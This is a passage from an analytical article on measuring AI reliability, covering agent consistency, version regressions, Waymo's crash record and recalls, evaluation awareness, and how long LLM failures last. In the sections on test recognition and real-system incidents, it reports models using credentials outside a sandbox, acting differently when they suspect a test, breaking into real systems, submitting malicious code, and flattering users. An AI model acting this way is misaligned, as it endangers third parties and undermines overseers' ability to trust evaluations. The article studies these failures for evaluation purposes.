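An agent can be well calibrated on average even if its confidence is no higher on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. The tracker uses AUC, as the chest X-ray study did, to measure how well confidence separates an agent's successes from its failures. The most accurate agent, which averaged 80.0% on the two benchmarks, had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than chance. A person checking its least confident answers would catch few more errors than by checking answers at random.

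The improvement in reliability looks small partly because of the scale. Among the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and all 15 agents score at least 0.84 on it, which leaves little room for improvement. The overall score can also make a weak agent look good. On GAIA, an agent with 25.7% accuracy has the same reliability, 0.82, as one with 76.2% accuracy.

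### Consistent success and consistent failure

Repeated failure raises outcome consistency as much as repeated success does. The least accurate agent on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA succeeds in only 12.9% of runs. Because it fails most tasks every time, its outcome consistency is still 0.84, the same as the most accurate agent's.

Outcome consistency partly depends on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. If an agent's accuracy is A, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2A − 1)². The minimum is zero at 50% accuracy, 0.55 at 12.9% and 0.81 at 95%. The researchers found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Another possible reason is that there are more tasks that smaller models never solve.

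The same issue affects comparisons between versions. The table below compares two OpenAI models, using the GAIA results and Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The last two rows are calculated from the first two, assuming accuracy is the average over the same five runs. The chance of a success followed by a failure is then (1 − C) × 5/16, where C is outcome consistency.

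| Measure | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Success in both of two runs | 20% | 50% | 54% | 74% |
| Chance that a success is followed by a failure | 40% | 20% | 11% | 7% |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled, but outcome consistency barely changed. Two runs of the same task had different outcomes about 26% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 25% with GPT-5.5. But after completing a task, GPT-5.5 was only half as likely as GPT-5.2 to fail it the next time, so it is a much better choice for someone who needs a task that worked once to work again.

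Some of the accuracy gain may come from different settings. The researchers also tested GPT-5.2 at a medium reasoning setting, and the table uses the entry without that label. On τ-bench, the small rise in consistency could easily be chance. With only 26 tasks, one failure on a task the model otherwise always completes lowers the score by about 0.025.

GPT-5.5 also broke a rule more often than GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (6.4% of cases versus 5.1%). The difference is too small to show that the newer model is worse, but the general fall in violations did not clearly continue between these two models. Across all models, the most common violation was getting a charge or refund wrong.

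The study covered only two benchmarks and used one scaffold for each. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, and a different one could give different results. An AI judge assessed the safety violations and may have made mistakes. The study also set the temperature to zero, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in use, where operators sometimes choose a higher temperature to improve accuracy.

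Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. This is true at 100% accuracy, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and by the minimum above, consistency must rise as accuracy approaches 100%. At 80% accuracy, however, the minimum is only 0.36, so two agents with the same accuracy can still differ greatly in how predictable their failures are.

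### Chatbots that change their answers

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, whereas benchmark runs usually take place close together and on fixed tasks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the first results, from 22 questions ranging from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact checkers scored the answers on accuracy, sourcing, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

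Many answers were accurate and reliable, and there were only a handful of clear consistency failures. In one of them, a model abandoned a coherent answer. If a chatbot answers a question correctly on 69 days out of 70, it scores 98.6%, but everyone who asks on the other day may get the wrong answer.

The charity also found errors that a test of consistency alone would miss, because a chatbot could give the same wrong answer every day. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a separate analysis, Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims online, both before and after the charity published articles about them.

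When a chatbot's answer changes from one day to the next, an outsider often can't tell why. The model may have generated different words by chance, a web search may have returned different pages, or the company may have switched to a new version of the model. A new version can make a correct answer wrong for as long as that version stays in use.

### Cases that a new version breaks

Suppose a developer tests an old and a new version of a system on the same 1,000 cases. The new version fixes 80 cases that the old one got wrong and breaks 30 that it got right:

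| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 820 | 30 | 850 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 85% to 90%. If each case belongs to a different user, 80 users gain a correct answer and 30 lose one. Those 30 cases are regressions, which researchers also call negative flips. The change in accuracy shows only the difference between the two kinds of flip:

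change in accuracy = share of cases fixed − share of cases broken

The same rise from 85% to 90% could occur with anywhere from 0 to 100 broken cases, so a developer has to compare the versions case by case to find out how many users are worse off.

Regressions can do harm out of proportion to their number, because people learn when they can trust a system. For example, office staff might check a system's work only on the kinds of case it used to get wrong, which let them catch all 150 of the old version's errors. The new version makes only 100 errors, but staff still check the same kinds of case, so they catch the 70 old errors that remain and the 30 new ones reach customers.

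*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an update can make an AI system more accurate but make the human-AI team perform worse, and proposed a training method that penalizes new errors. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) used the term "negative flips" for images that an old classifier labels correctly and a new one gets wrong. To make these less likely, the paper proposed giving extra weight to training examples that the old model classified correctly.

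*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how well two versions of GPT-4 could tell whether numbers were prime. The March 2023 version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, so at least 33 of every hundred questions went from right to wrong. Accuracy fell partly because the model responded differently to instructions to reason step by step. GPT-3.5, an older and generally weaker model, improved on the same task over the same period.

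More recent work has tried to reduce regressions while keeping the benefits of an update. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues studied models that developers had adapted to particular tasks and then rebuilt on a newer base model. Some answers went from right to wrong even when the developers repeated the same task training. Adding a component trained to keep the new model compatible with the old one reduced these negative flips by up to 40% when the base model changed from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

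Inconsistent models make regressions harder to count. By the estimate above, GPT-5.5 has about a 12.5% chance of succeeding on a GAIA task in one run and failing in the next. If a tester ran the unchanged model twice on all 165 tasks, about 21 tasks would appear to have regressed. A tester who runs an old and a new version once each will mistake similar chance failures for regressions caused by the update.

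The remedy is to run both versions several times. If a task succeeds in all five runs of the old version and fails in all five runs of the new one, that is strong evidence of a regression. If the true success rate had stayed at 50%, the chance of that result would be about 1 in 1,000.

### Unfinished answers and wrong answers

Even a repeatable regression doesn't show that a model has lost an ability. A new version may write longer explanations and reach the length limit before it gives its answer. Most scoring systems treat that as an ordinary error, although a higher limit might fix it.

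In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) separated unfinished answers from wrong ones in 2,550 responses by three Qwen and two DeepSeek models. The models answered mathematics problems and multiple-choice science questions, and had to give their reasoning before the final answer. Most tests limited each response to 2,048 tokens (words and word fragments).

At that limit, 49 of the Qwen models' 450 mathematics responses (10.9%) ended without a final answer, compared with 5 of the DeepSeek models' 300 (1.7%). All the responses to the science questions were complete. The researchers then gave the DeepSeek models the same mathematics problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and no response ran out of space. Of the five that had been unfinished, three were now right and two were wrong, so the longer limit fixed only some of the failures.

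The marking method also affected the comparison. An automatic program that checked for equivalent answers put the DeepSeek models 7.9 points behind Qwen in mathematics. Three AI judges then re-marked some of the answers the program had rejected. When the researchers counted an answer as correct only if all three judges agreed, the DeepSeek models were 6.9 points ahead.

Yang and Hou warn against attributing this entirely to the marking, because the judges saw 70 of the 75 DeepSeek responses that the program had not accepted, but only 24 of Qwen's 77. This difference matters less than it appears to, because 49 of the 53 Qwen responses that the judges did not see were unfinished and had no answer to mark. Even if the other four were all correct, Qwen would gain only 0.9 points.

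The unfinished responses could make a larger difference. If Qwen had had enough space to finish all 49 and had got them right, its accuracy would have risen by 10.9 points, enough to put it ahead again even if the DeepSeek models had also finished their five. The researchers did not run Qwen's mathematics test at the higher limit, so the results don't show which group of models is better at mathematics when neither runs out of space.

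## Failures that appear outside test conditions

Repeated runs measure how a system behaves under test conditions, but people often use it under other conditions. A measured failure rate applies to the mix of cases in the test, which statisticians call a distribution. Like the overall accuracy in the first section, the overall failure rate is a weighted sum, in this case of the failure rates under each condition. A condition that never occurs in the test has a weight of zero, so failures under it don't affect the score, however common they are in use.

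Suppose a system fails 1% of the cases in a test, and 5% of its real work involves conditions the test leaves out. Even if the test matches the other 95% perfectly, the failure rate in use could be anywhere from 0.95%, if the system never fails under the missing conditions, to 5.95%, if it always does. A larger test of the same kind would measure the 1% more precisely and eventually catch failures that are merely rare, but it wouldn't narrow this range because it would still leave out the same conditions.

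### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars are a good example because both their average safety and some of their specific failures are publicly documented. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer injury crashes over the same distance.

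The human figure includes an allowance for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such allowance for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and those were also 82% less common.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a similar reduction over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. The institute also warned that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

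These comparisons depend on where people and Waymo's cars drive. Taxi trips are concentrated in dense areas, where crashes are more common, so Waymo (2025) weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive. In data through July 2024, this weighting raised the human injury-crash rate from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles. The same fleet, with one injury crash per million miles, would appear 66% safer than people using the first rate and 74% safer using the second.

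Weighting can correct only for conditions the data cover. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the figures for human mileage are annual averages. Its cities get little snow, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about driving in snow. The human crash rate also excludes freeways. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison.

### Construction zones and school buses

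Knutsson reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* that Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In six incidents on April 11 and 19, 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

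Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update. It described the recall in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator. The software had failed to recognize construction zones, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The update addressed both problems and made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on June 25 and had updated every driverless vehicle by June 29.

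Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the fall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Another car tried to get around police who were holding back traffic. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the department cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones after corrective actions that followed the May incidents. Waymo paused freeway driving nationwide and filed a second recall, but had no final remedy by the end of November.

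The school-bus failure began as a regression in a Waymo software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software includes features that keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, it sometimes treated a car waiting for a stopped school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behavior and no collisions. The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents by late November 2025, according to an NHTSA email (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

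Waymo deployed a fix to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses, but they continued to do so. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, says NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether the fix failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

The table also includes a third failure, in which cars did not stay stopped for an officer directing traffic by hand.

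| Failure | Known events before the fix was complete | Fix | Known events afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering freeway construction zones | At least 13 in April and May 2026 | Software update, June 2026 | 11 between October 1 and November 9, 2026 |
| Passing stopped school buses | 12 citations, September to November 2025 | Software update, November 2025 | Most of the violations NHTSA is investigating |
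| Not staying stopped for hand signals | At least one collision | Software update, completed November 6, 2026 | Too early to judge |

The first two failures recurred after a fix. As with the court cases about invented citations, the counts alone don't show whether the rates fell, because they don't include how many closures or stopped school buses the cars encountered before and after each update. But the recurrence shows that each fix missed some situations the cars later met.

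A system can also handle two conditions separately and fail when they occur together. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Tests on flooded city streets and on dry, fast roads could miss this failure. Just 20 yes-or-no features, such as rain, darkness or a missing lane marking, produce more than a million combinations, so no road test can cover them all.

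### Why the average and the failures are both real

The construction-zone entries caused no reported collisions or injuries, so they added nothing to Waymo's injury-crash rate. Even if each of the 13 entries in April and May had caused an injury crash, and Waymo had counted them all, its total would have risen only from about 182 to 195. Human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's reduction relative to them would have been 81% instead of 82%.

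Waymo's main figures also pool every driverless mile to date, across many software versions. If a new version doubled the injury-crash rate for the next 20 million miles, the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.72, and Waymo could still report 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Pooling makes the estimate of the company's overall effect on safety more reliable, but it can hide a decline in the latest version.

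These failures don't make the average misleading about what it measures. If the estimate is right, Waymo's cars have had hundreds fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have, which matters a great deal to people on city streets. But someone repairing a freeway at night needs to know how often a car drives into a closed lane, and the average doesn't include that. The lack of injuries in 24 such entries so far is weak evidence that they are safe. By the 3/n rule, it is consistent with an injury risk of up to about 12% per entry, assuming the entries were independent.

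The events probably weren't independent, since five happened on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas human drivers vary more. But shared software also meant Waymo could update its whole driverless fleet in two weeks. People make these mistakes too. Waymo reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the school bus recall, but its recall report doesn't give the figure, so a reader can't tell whether the cars were worse than people.

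California's order fits both kinds of evidence because it removed the cars from the roads where the failure occurred and left them on the surface streets where their crash record is strong.

### Tests that a model may recognize

Being tested can itself affect how a language model behaves. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be in a test. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a low failure rate in testing may not carry over to ordinary work, even if the test tasks closely resemble that work.

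In results from November 2026, Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a program can reach, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic said makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

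Suppose the model suspects a test in a share s of the scenarios. Let b_test be its rate of misconduct in those scenarios and b_real its rate in the rest. The measured rate is then

s × b_test + (1 − s) × b_real

Since b_test can't be below zero, b_real can't be higher than the measured rate divided by (1 − s). For a measured rate of 3.1%, the limits are as follows:

| Share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test | Highest possible rate in the other scenarios |
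|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 96% | 78% |

These are upper limits, so the true rate could be far lower. But as suspicion becomes more common, fewer scenarios remain that resemble real use, so the same low score rules out less.

Recognition alone could explain the drop from 39% to 3.1% only if Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in at least 92% of scenarios, assuming it behaved as badly as Mythos 5 in the rest. At exactly 92%, it could never misbehave when it suspected a test. Such a high share is possible. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. However, that was a different test, and a model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it.

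The result for Opus 5.5 suggests otherwise. It used outside credentials or files about as rarely as Mythos 5.2 did, and it is probably among the models that voiced suspicion less often. If so, frequent suspicion isn't necessary for a low rate. Most plausibly, conduct improved between Mythos 5 and the later models, but the sandbox figures aren't enough to determine by how much.

### When the test reaches real systems

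A model that suspects it is being tested could also behave worse, because it may conclude that nobody can get hurt. Several incidents in 2026 show why that matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

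In Anthropic's four cases, the testers planned to measure what a model does when its actions have no outside effects, but the actions did have outside effects. The incidents show that a model can't safely treat a test as permission to ignore signs of real harm. They don't provide a failure rate for ordinary use, since most users don't ask a model to attack anything.

During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. AISI later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model in these replays that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This is evidence against the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the target was imaginary, although the model may not have believed what it was told.

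When AISI asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful. A test of questions about right conduct would therefore have missed the failure. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the uncertainty is the same as with the sandbox results. The original test ran with Anthropic's cyber safeguards off, so its outcome describes the model and not the product customers use.

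### Separating better conduct from recognition

The simplest check is to sort existing test transcripts by whether the model said it suspected a test, then compare the rates of misconduct. A low rate in both groups would be encouraging. But scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways, such as offering a more obvious temptation, and a model can recognize a test without saying so.

A randomized comparison would be stronger. Testers could write two versions of each scenario, with the same task and the same opportunity for misconduct, and make one look more like ordinary work. If better conduct explains the low rate of misconduct, the rate should be about the same in both versions, say 3%. If the model's recognition of tests explains it, the rate might be 1% in the obvious tests and 20% in the realistic ones. The testers would also have to confirm that the model was less suspicious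 of the realistic version. If it suspected both versions equally, equal rates of misconduct would show little about how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

Researchers can also look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model recognizes a test, weaken that pattern and run the scenarios again. A rise in misconduct would suggest that recognizing the test had been suppressing it. Interfering with a model can also disrupt other abilities, so researchers would need to check that equally large changes to unrelated patterns do not increase misconduct just as much.

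The most direct evidence would come from real use. Anthropic found that an earlier model worked around a filter or permission check in less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, but most of those outputs probably gave it no occasion to do so. To compare real use with the sandbox, Anthropic would need to count the sessions in which a model could have used credentials or files it wasn't supposed to, and then calculate the share in which it did. If about 100 such sessions showed no misconduct, the 3/n rule would put an upper bound of 3% on the rate, close to the sandbox result.

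## How often failures outlast general improvement

Examples of persistent failures prove that some failures persist, but they don't show how many do, because people choose them for being persistent. Suppose language models have 1,000 failure modes, and 50 of them stay as common as before in the next generation. Someone looking for persistent failures could accurately describe ten of those 50, and the article would look much the same if the number were 500. To estimate the share that persists, researchers have to choose failures without regard to whether they persisted, then test all of them on newer models.

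Re-testing published failures on later models can exaggerate how fast failures fade. Researchers are more likely to publish a failure when its rate is high, and a high rate is partly a quirk of the model they tested. For example, a set of failures might each have an average rate of 20%, varying from model to model with no trend over time. If researchers publish only the failures that reach 30% in the model they test, later models will still average 20% on them, and the failures will seem to have shrunk by at least a third on average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

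Publishing delays have the opposite effect, making old failures look current. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 published evaluations of language models. The median model was 474 days old when the evaluation came out. Of the evaluations published in 2026, 69% tested a model at least a year old, and a tenth tested one more than three and a half years old. Turner's *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026) gives the example of an April 2026 journal article, which reported that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. All of the article's AI answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

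### Fifty findings on newer models

The best evidence on how long failures last comes from Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. ("LLM" stands for large language model.) They took 50 widely cited findings and repeated each one's setup on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They then fitted a line to show how the effect changed with the models' release dates, and compared it with the original:

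e = effect in newer models / effect in the original paper

If newer models show the effect at its original strength, e is 1, and if they no longer show it at all, e is 0. A finding counts as expired if the fitted value on September 30, 2026, is 0.2 or less.

| Verdict | Findings | What they concern |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Mostly failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or missing facts in the middle of a long text |
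| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Social biases, invented software packages, jailbreaks and others |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Praise that follows the user's preference, AI judges' preference for their own answers, uneven choice of random numbers |

The first section defines persistent failures as those whose rate does not fall. At most about 11 of the 50 findings (22%) qualify, and some of the eight in the "persists" row may have shrunk a little. If the 50 were a random sample of all findings about language models, the share among all findings could plausibly be from 13% to 35%. However, the 50 are widely cited findings rather than a random sample, and not all of them are harmful failures.

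The expired findings covered several subjects. Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired, as had six of the eleven about sycophancy and deception, compared with eleven of the other thirty. Differences this large could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

A Russian news report on the study, Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), says that the original papers were published between late 2022 and late 2025 and that the flaws lasted about 16 months on average. Models stopped reasoning too long about simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the habit. A stereotype of Black women as resilient lasted more than three years. About 60% of the flaws were still visible in new models two years after publication.

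The average life of 16 months probably covers only the 22 findings that have expired, since the other 28 have no end date yet. That would explain why the average is so short even though 60% of findings survived for two years. If those 28 had lasted 28 months on average so far, the average for all 50 would already be almost 23 months, and it would keep rising for as long as any of them survived.

The lifetimes of individual findings are rough estimates. The 20 models came out over 26 months, or about one every 40 days, which is too infrequent to measure a six-week lifetime precisely. A finding from early 2023 could also have stopped holding well before the first of these models came out in July 2024.

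### What "expired" can hide

An expired failure may still be fairly common, because the threshold is relative. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited were fake. A fifth of that is 11%, so the finding could count as expired while 11% of references were still fake. The actual improvement was much larger. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented a reference, and Turner describes the rate for the most advanced models as at or approaching zero. Some other models still invent references.

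The fitted line is also a kind of average. If eight of ten recent models didn't show a failure and the other two showed it at full strength, the mean effect would be 0.2, low enough to count as expired, even though people using those two models would be no better off than before. Queen and Zou acknowledge that an expired effect can remain strong in individual models.

One of the expired findings was that models preferred abstracts written by AI. The fitted trend has since passed zero, so newer models may prefer abstracts written by humans rather than have no preference.

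Repeating the original setup makes old and new results comparable, but a model can lose a behavior in one setup and keep it in another. *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?* (Korpman, 2026) gives an extreme example. Since 2025 Anthropic has tested how often two copies of Claude, left to talk to each other, drift into spiritual language. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in only 5% of these conversations, but in 98% of monologues by a single copy. By Opus 4.8 the monologue rate had fallen to 3.5%, though other prompts could still bring the behavior back. Spiritual language is more of an oddity than a failure, but someone who tracked only the two-copy test would have concluded several versions too early that it had almost vanished.

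The same caution applies to invented references. The 2023 prompts asked for short literature reviews. In the *HalluHard* test, which asked about obscure research, 28% of GPT-5.2's claims had a faulty reference when the model couldn't search the web. Well-known prompts, such as counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", may also end up in the training data of later models, which could help them with the exact wording more than with the task.

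Finally, the total gives every finding the same weight. The expired list includes both miscounted letters and leaked private details from meeting summaries, although the leaks do far more harm. Jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, are two of the most serious security problems, and both have only weakened.

The 44% figure probably overstates how often failures in general fade. Regression to the mean raises it, and developers have more reason to work on failures that many people cite. The list also ends in 2025, so it leaves out failures that first appeared in 2026, such as models breaking into real companies' systems during security tests.

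### Two kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In the Stanford re-test, newer models had largely stopped abandoning correct answers when users challenged them, but their praise followed the user's own preference more closely than older models' praise did. A single score that weighted these two behaviors equally could show no change.

Other evidence is consistent with the first trend. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes fixed tests on models released over four years. In one test, whether a model held its position under pressure depended on its generation, and how it did so depended on the company that built it. University of Arizona's *Study*, which assessed seven models, reports that generative AI gives in to misinformed pressure and argument in conversation, and that one-off exchanges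 might not reveal this.

The evidence on excessive approval is more worrying. In a study in *Science* led by Myra Cheng, models that gave advice about personal conflicts often affirmed what users had done, even when it was harmful or illegal (Stanford University, 2026). All 11 systems in the study were sycophantic to some degree, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). Vucense, a technology site, reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. If people approved of 40 actions in a hundred, the models would approve of about 60.

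The study measured sycophancy at only one point in time, so it doesn't show that the problem has grown. But it suggests why developers might find sycophancy hard to remove. In a second experiment, with 2,400 participants, people who had talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less likely to apologize. They also rated its answers as more trustworthy and said they would ask AI for advice again.

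A company that trains its models on users' ratings can therefore make them more sycophantic without meaning to. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days of release. Users had complained that the chatbot praised any idea, even a plainly harmful one, and the company admitted that it had relied too heavily on momentary likes and dislikes, as Gubailovsky recounts.

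### Safety scores and general capability

If a failure fades simply because models become more capable, developers can remove it without doing anything new. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated how closely models' results on safety tests followed their general capability. They scored each model's capability using a weighted combination of its results on standard tests, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the difference between models as possible.

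Scores on many of the safety tests closely tracked general capability, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer can present ordinary progress in capability on such a test as progress in safety, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing". Scores on other safety tests had little relation to capability, and on a few tests more capable models did worse, for example because they knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

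A strong correlation between capability and safety scores doesn't prove that capability removes a failure. If developers make their models more capable every year and also spend more on safety training, safety scores will rise along with capability, even if the safety training caused all of the improvement in those scores. A weak correlation is easier to interpret, because it means that capability alone is not a reliable remedy.

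In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared successive models from several families and found a failure that grew as the models developed. Early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer. Larger models with more training in following instructions answered more questions correctly, but they also gave plausible wrong answers where earlier models had avoided answering.

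Both papers tested models well over two years old, and newer results show that neither pattern always holds. Gemini 4 Argon usually abstains when it doesn't know the answer, while GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever does. Resistance to jailbreaks still correlates only weakly with capability, which explained little of the variation between models in the UK AI Security Institute's comparison.

### Why some failures fade and others last

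The most natural explanation for many of the expired findings is that newer models are more capable. Counting letters, doing arithmetic in other bases and finding a fact in a long text are tasks with right answers, and more capable models make fewer mistakes in them. But developers knew about these weaknesses and may have trained specifically against them. The re-test can't separate the two causes, because newer models are more capable and may also have had more of this training. Comparing large and small models that one developer trained in the same way would be more informative, because any difference in the failure would come mainly from size.

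There is better evidence that developers' choices matter. If two companies' models are about equally capable but one resists attacks much better, capability can't explain the difference. As described earlier, the security institute thinks companies' effort matters most for safeguards. *Low-Cost Assays* found that models from different companies hold their positions in different ways, which also suggests that training choices affect how models behave. The trend across generations is harder to interpret. Models from many companies may have become firmer because they became more capable, or because all the companies had read the same research on sycophancy and trained their models against it.

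The way users reward models probably explains why models have become more sycophantic in their praise but less likely to abandon correct answers when challenged. A user who challenges a right answer and gets a wrong one may later notice the error and trust the model less. Flattery harms users less obviously, and participants in the *Science* study preferred it. The GPT-4o update is the closest thing to direct evidence, because OpenAI traced its sycophancy to users' ratings.

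But user rewards can't explain all three of the findings that grew stronger. Few users would reward an AI judge for favoring its own answers, or a model for choosing random numbers unevenly. *Low-Cost Assays* reports a related pattern in which 27 of 44 models, when asked to pick a word, answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries. Training a model to prefer highly rated answers might narrow its choices in this way as a side effect, and developers have little reason to correct a pattern that does them almost no harm.

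The remaining explanation is that failures last when nobody measures them. This is plausible, since a company can't easily track a problem it has no test for. The Stanford re-test can't confirm it, though, because researchers had measured all 50 failures, which left no unmeasured group for comparison. The results do show that measurement isn't enough to fix a failure, because the 11 findings that persisted or grew had also received wide attention.

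Researchers could test this explanation by writing tests for 50 unpublished failures and running them on old and new models alongside the tests for the 50 published ones. If the published failures had faded much more, attention from researchers and developers would be a likely reason. The researchers would have to choose the unpublished failures without looking at how badly the old models did on them, and rerun the published tests on the old models instead of relying on the original figures. Otherwise, regression to the mean could produce the same result.

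The old models would have to be the same as when researchers first tested them, and a model's name doesn't guarantee that. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed between the tests. Both tests used the same model name, which the provider can assign to updated versions. Even when the version is fixed, small changes need caution because a model can answer the same question differently when asked again. In the 2023 comparison of GPT versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, this happened 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. The 2026 paper also reviews earlier studies of change over time, none of which states how small a change it could have detected.

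## Designing metrics that expose a chosen failure

To find out whether a particular failure is becoming less common, a developer needs a metric that changes when that failure does and not otherwise. The developer has to decide what counts as the failure, which cases to measure it on, how much weight to give each error, and how to combine the results. A poor choice at any of these steps can hide the failure again or produce a better score when a change makes the system less useful.

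### What counts as the failure

Researchers often measure sycophancy with a flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes after a user pushes back. But sometimes a model should change its answer. On the same test, a model that changes 30 wrong answers to right ones has the same flip rate as a model that changes 30 right answers to wrong ones.

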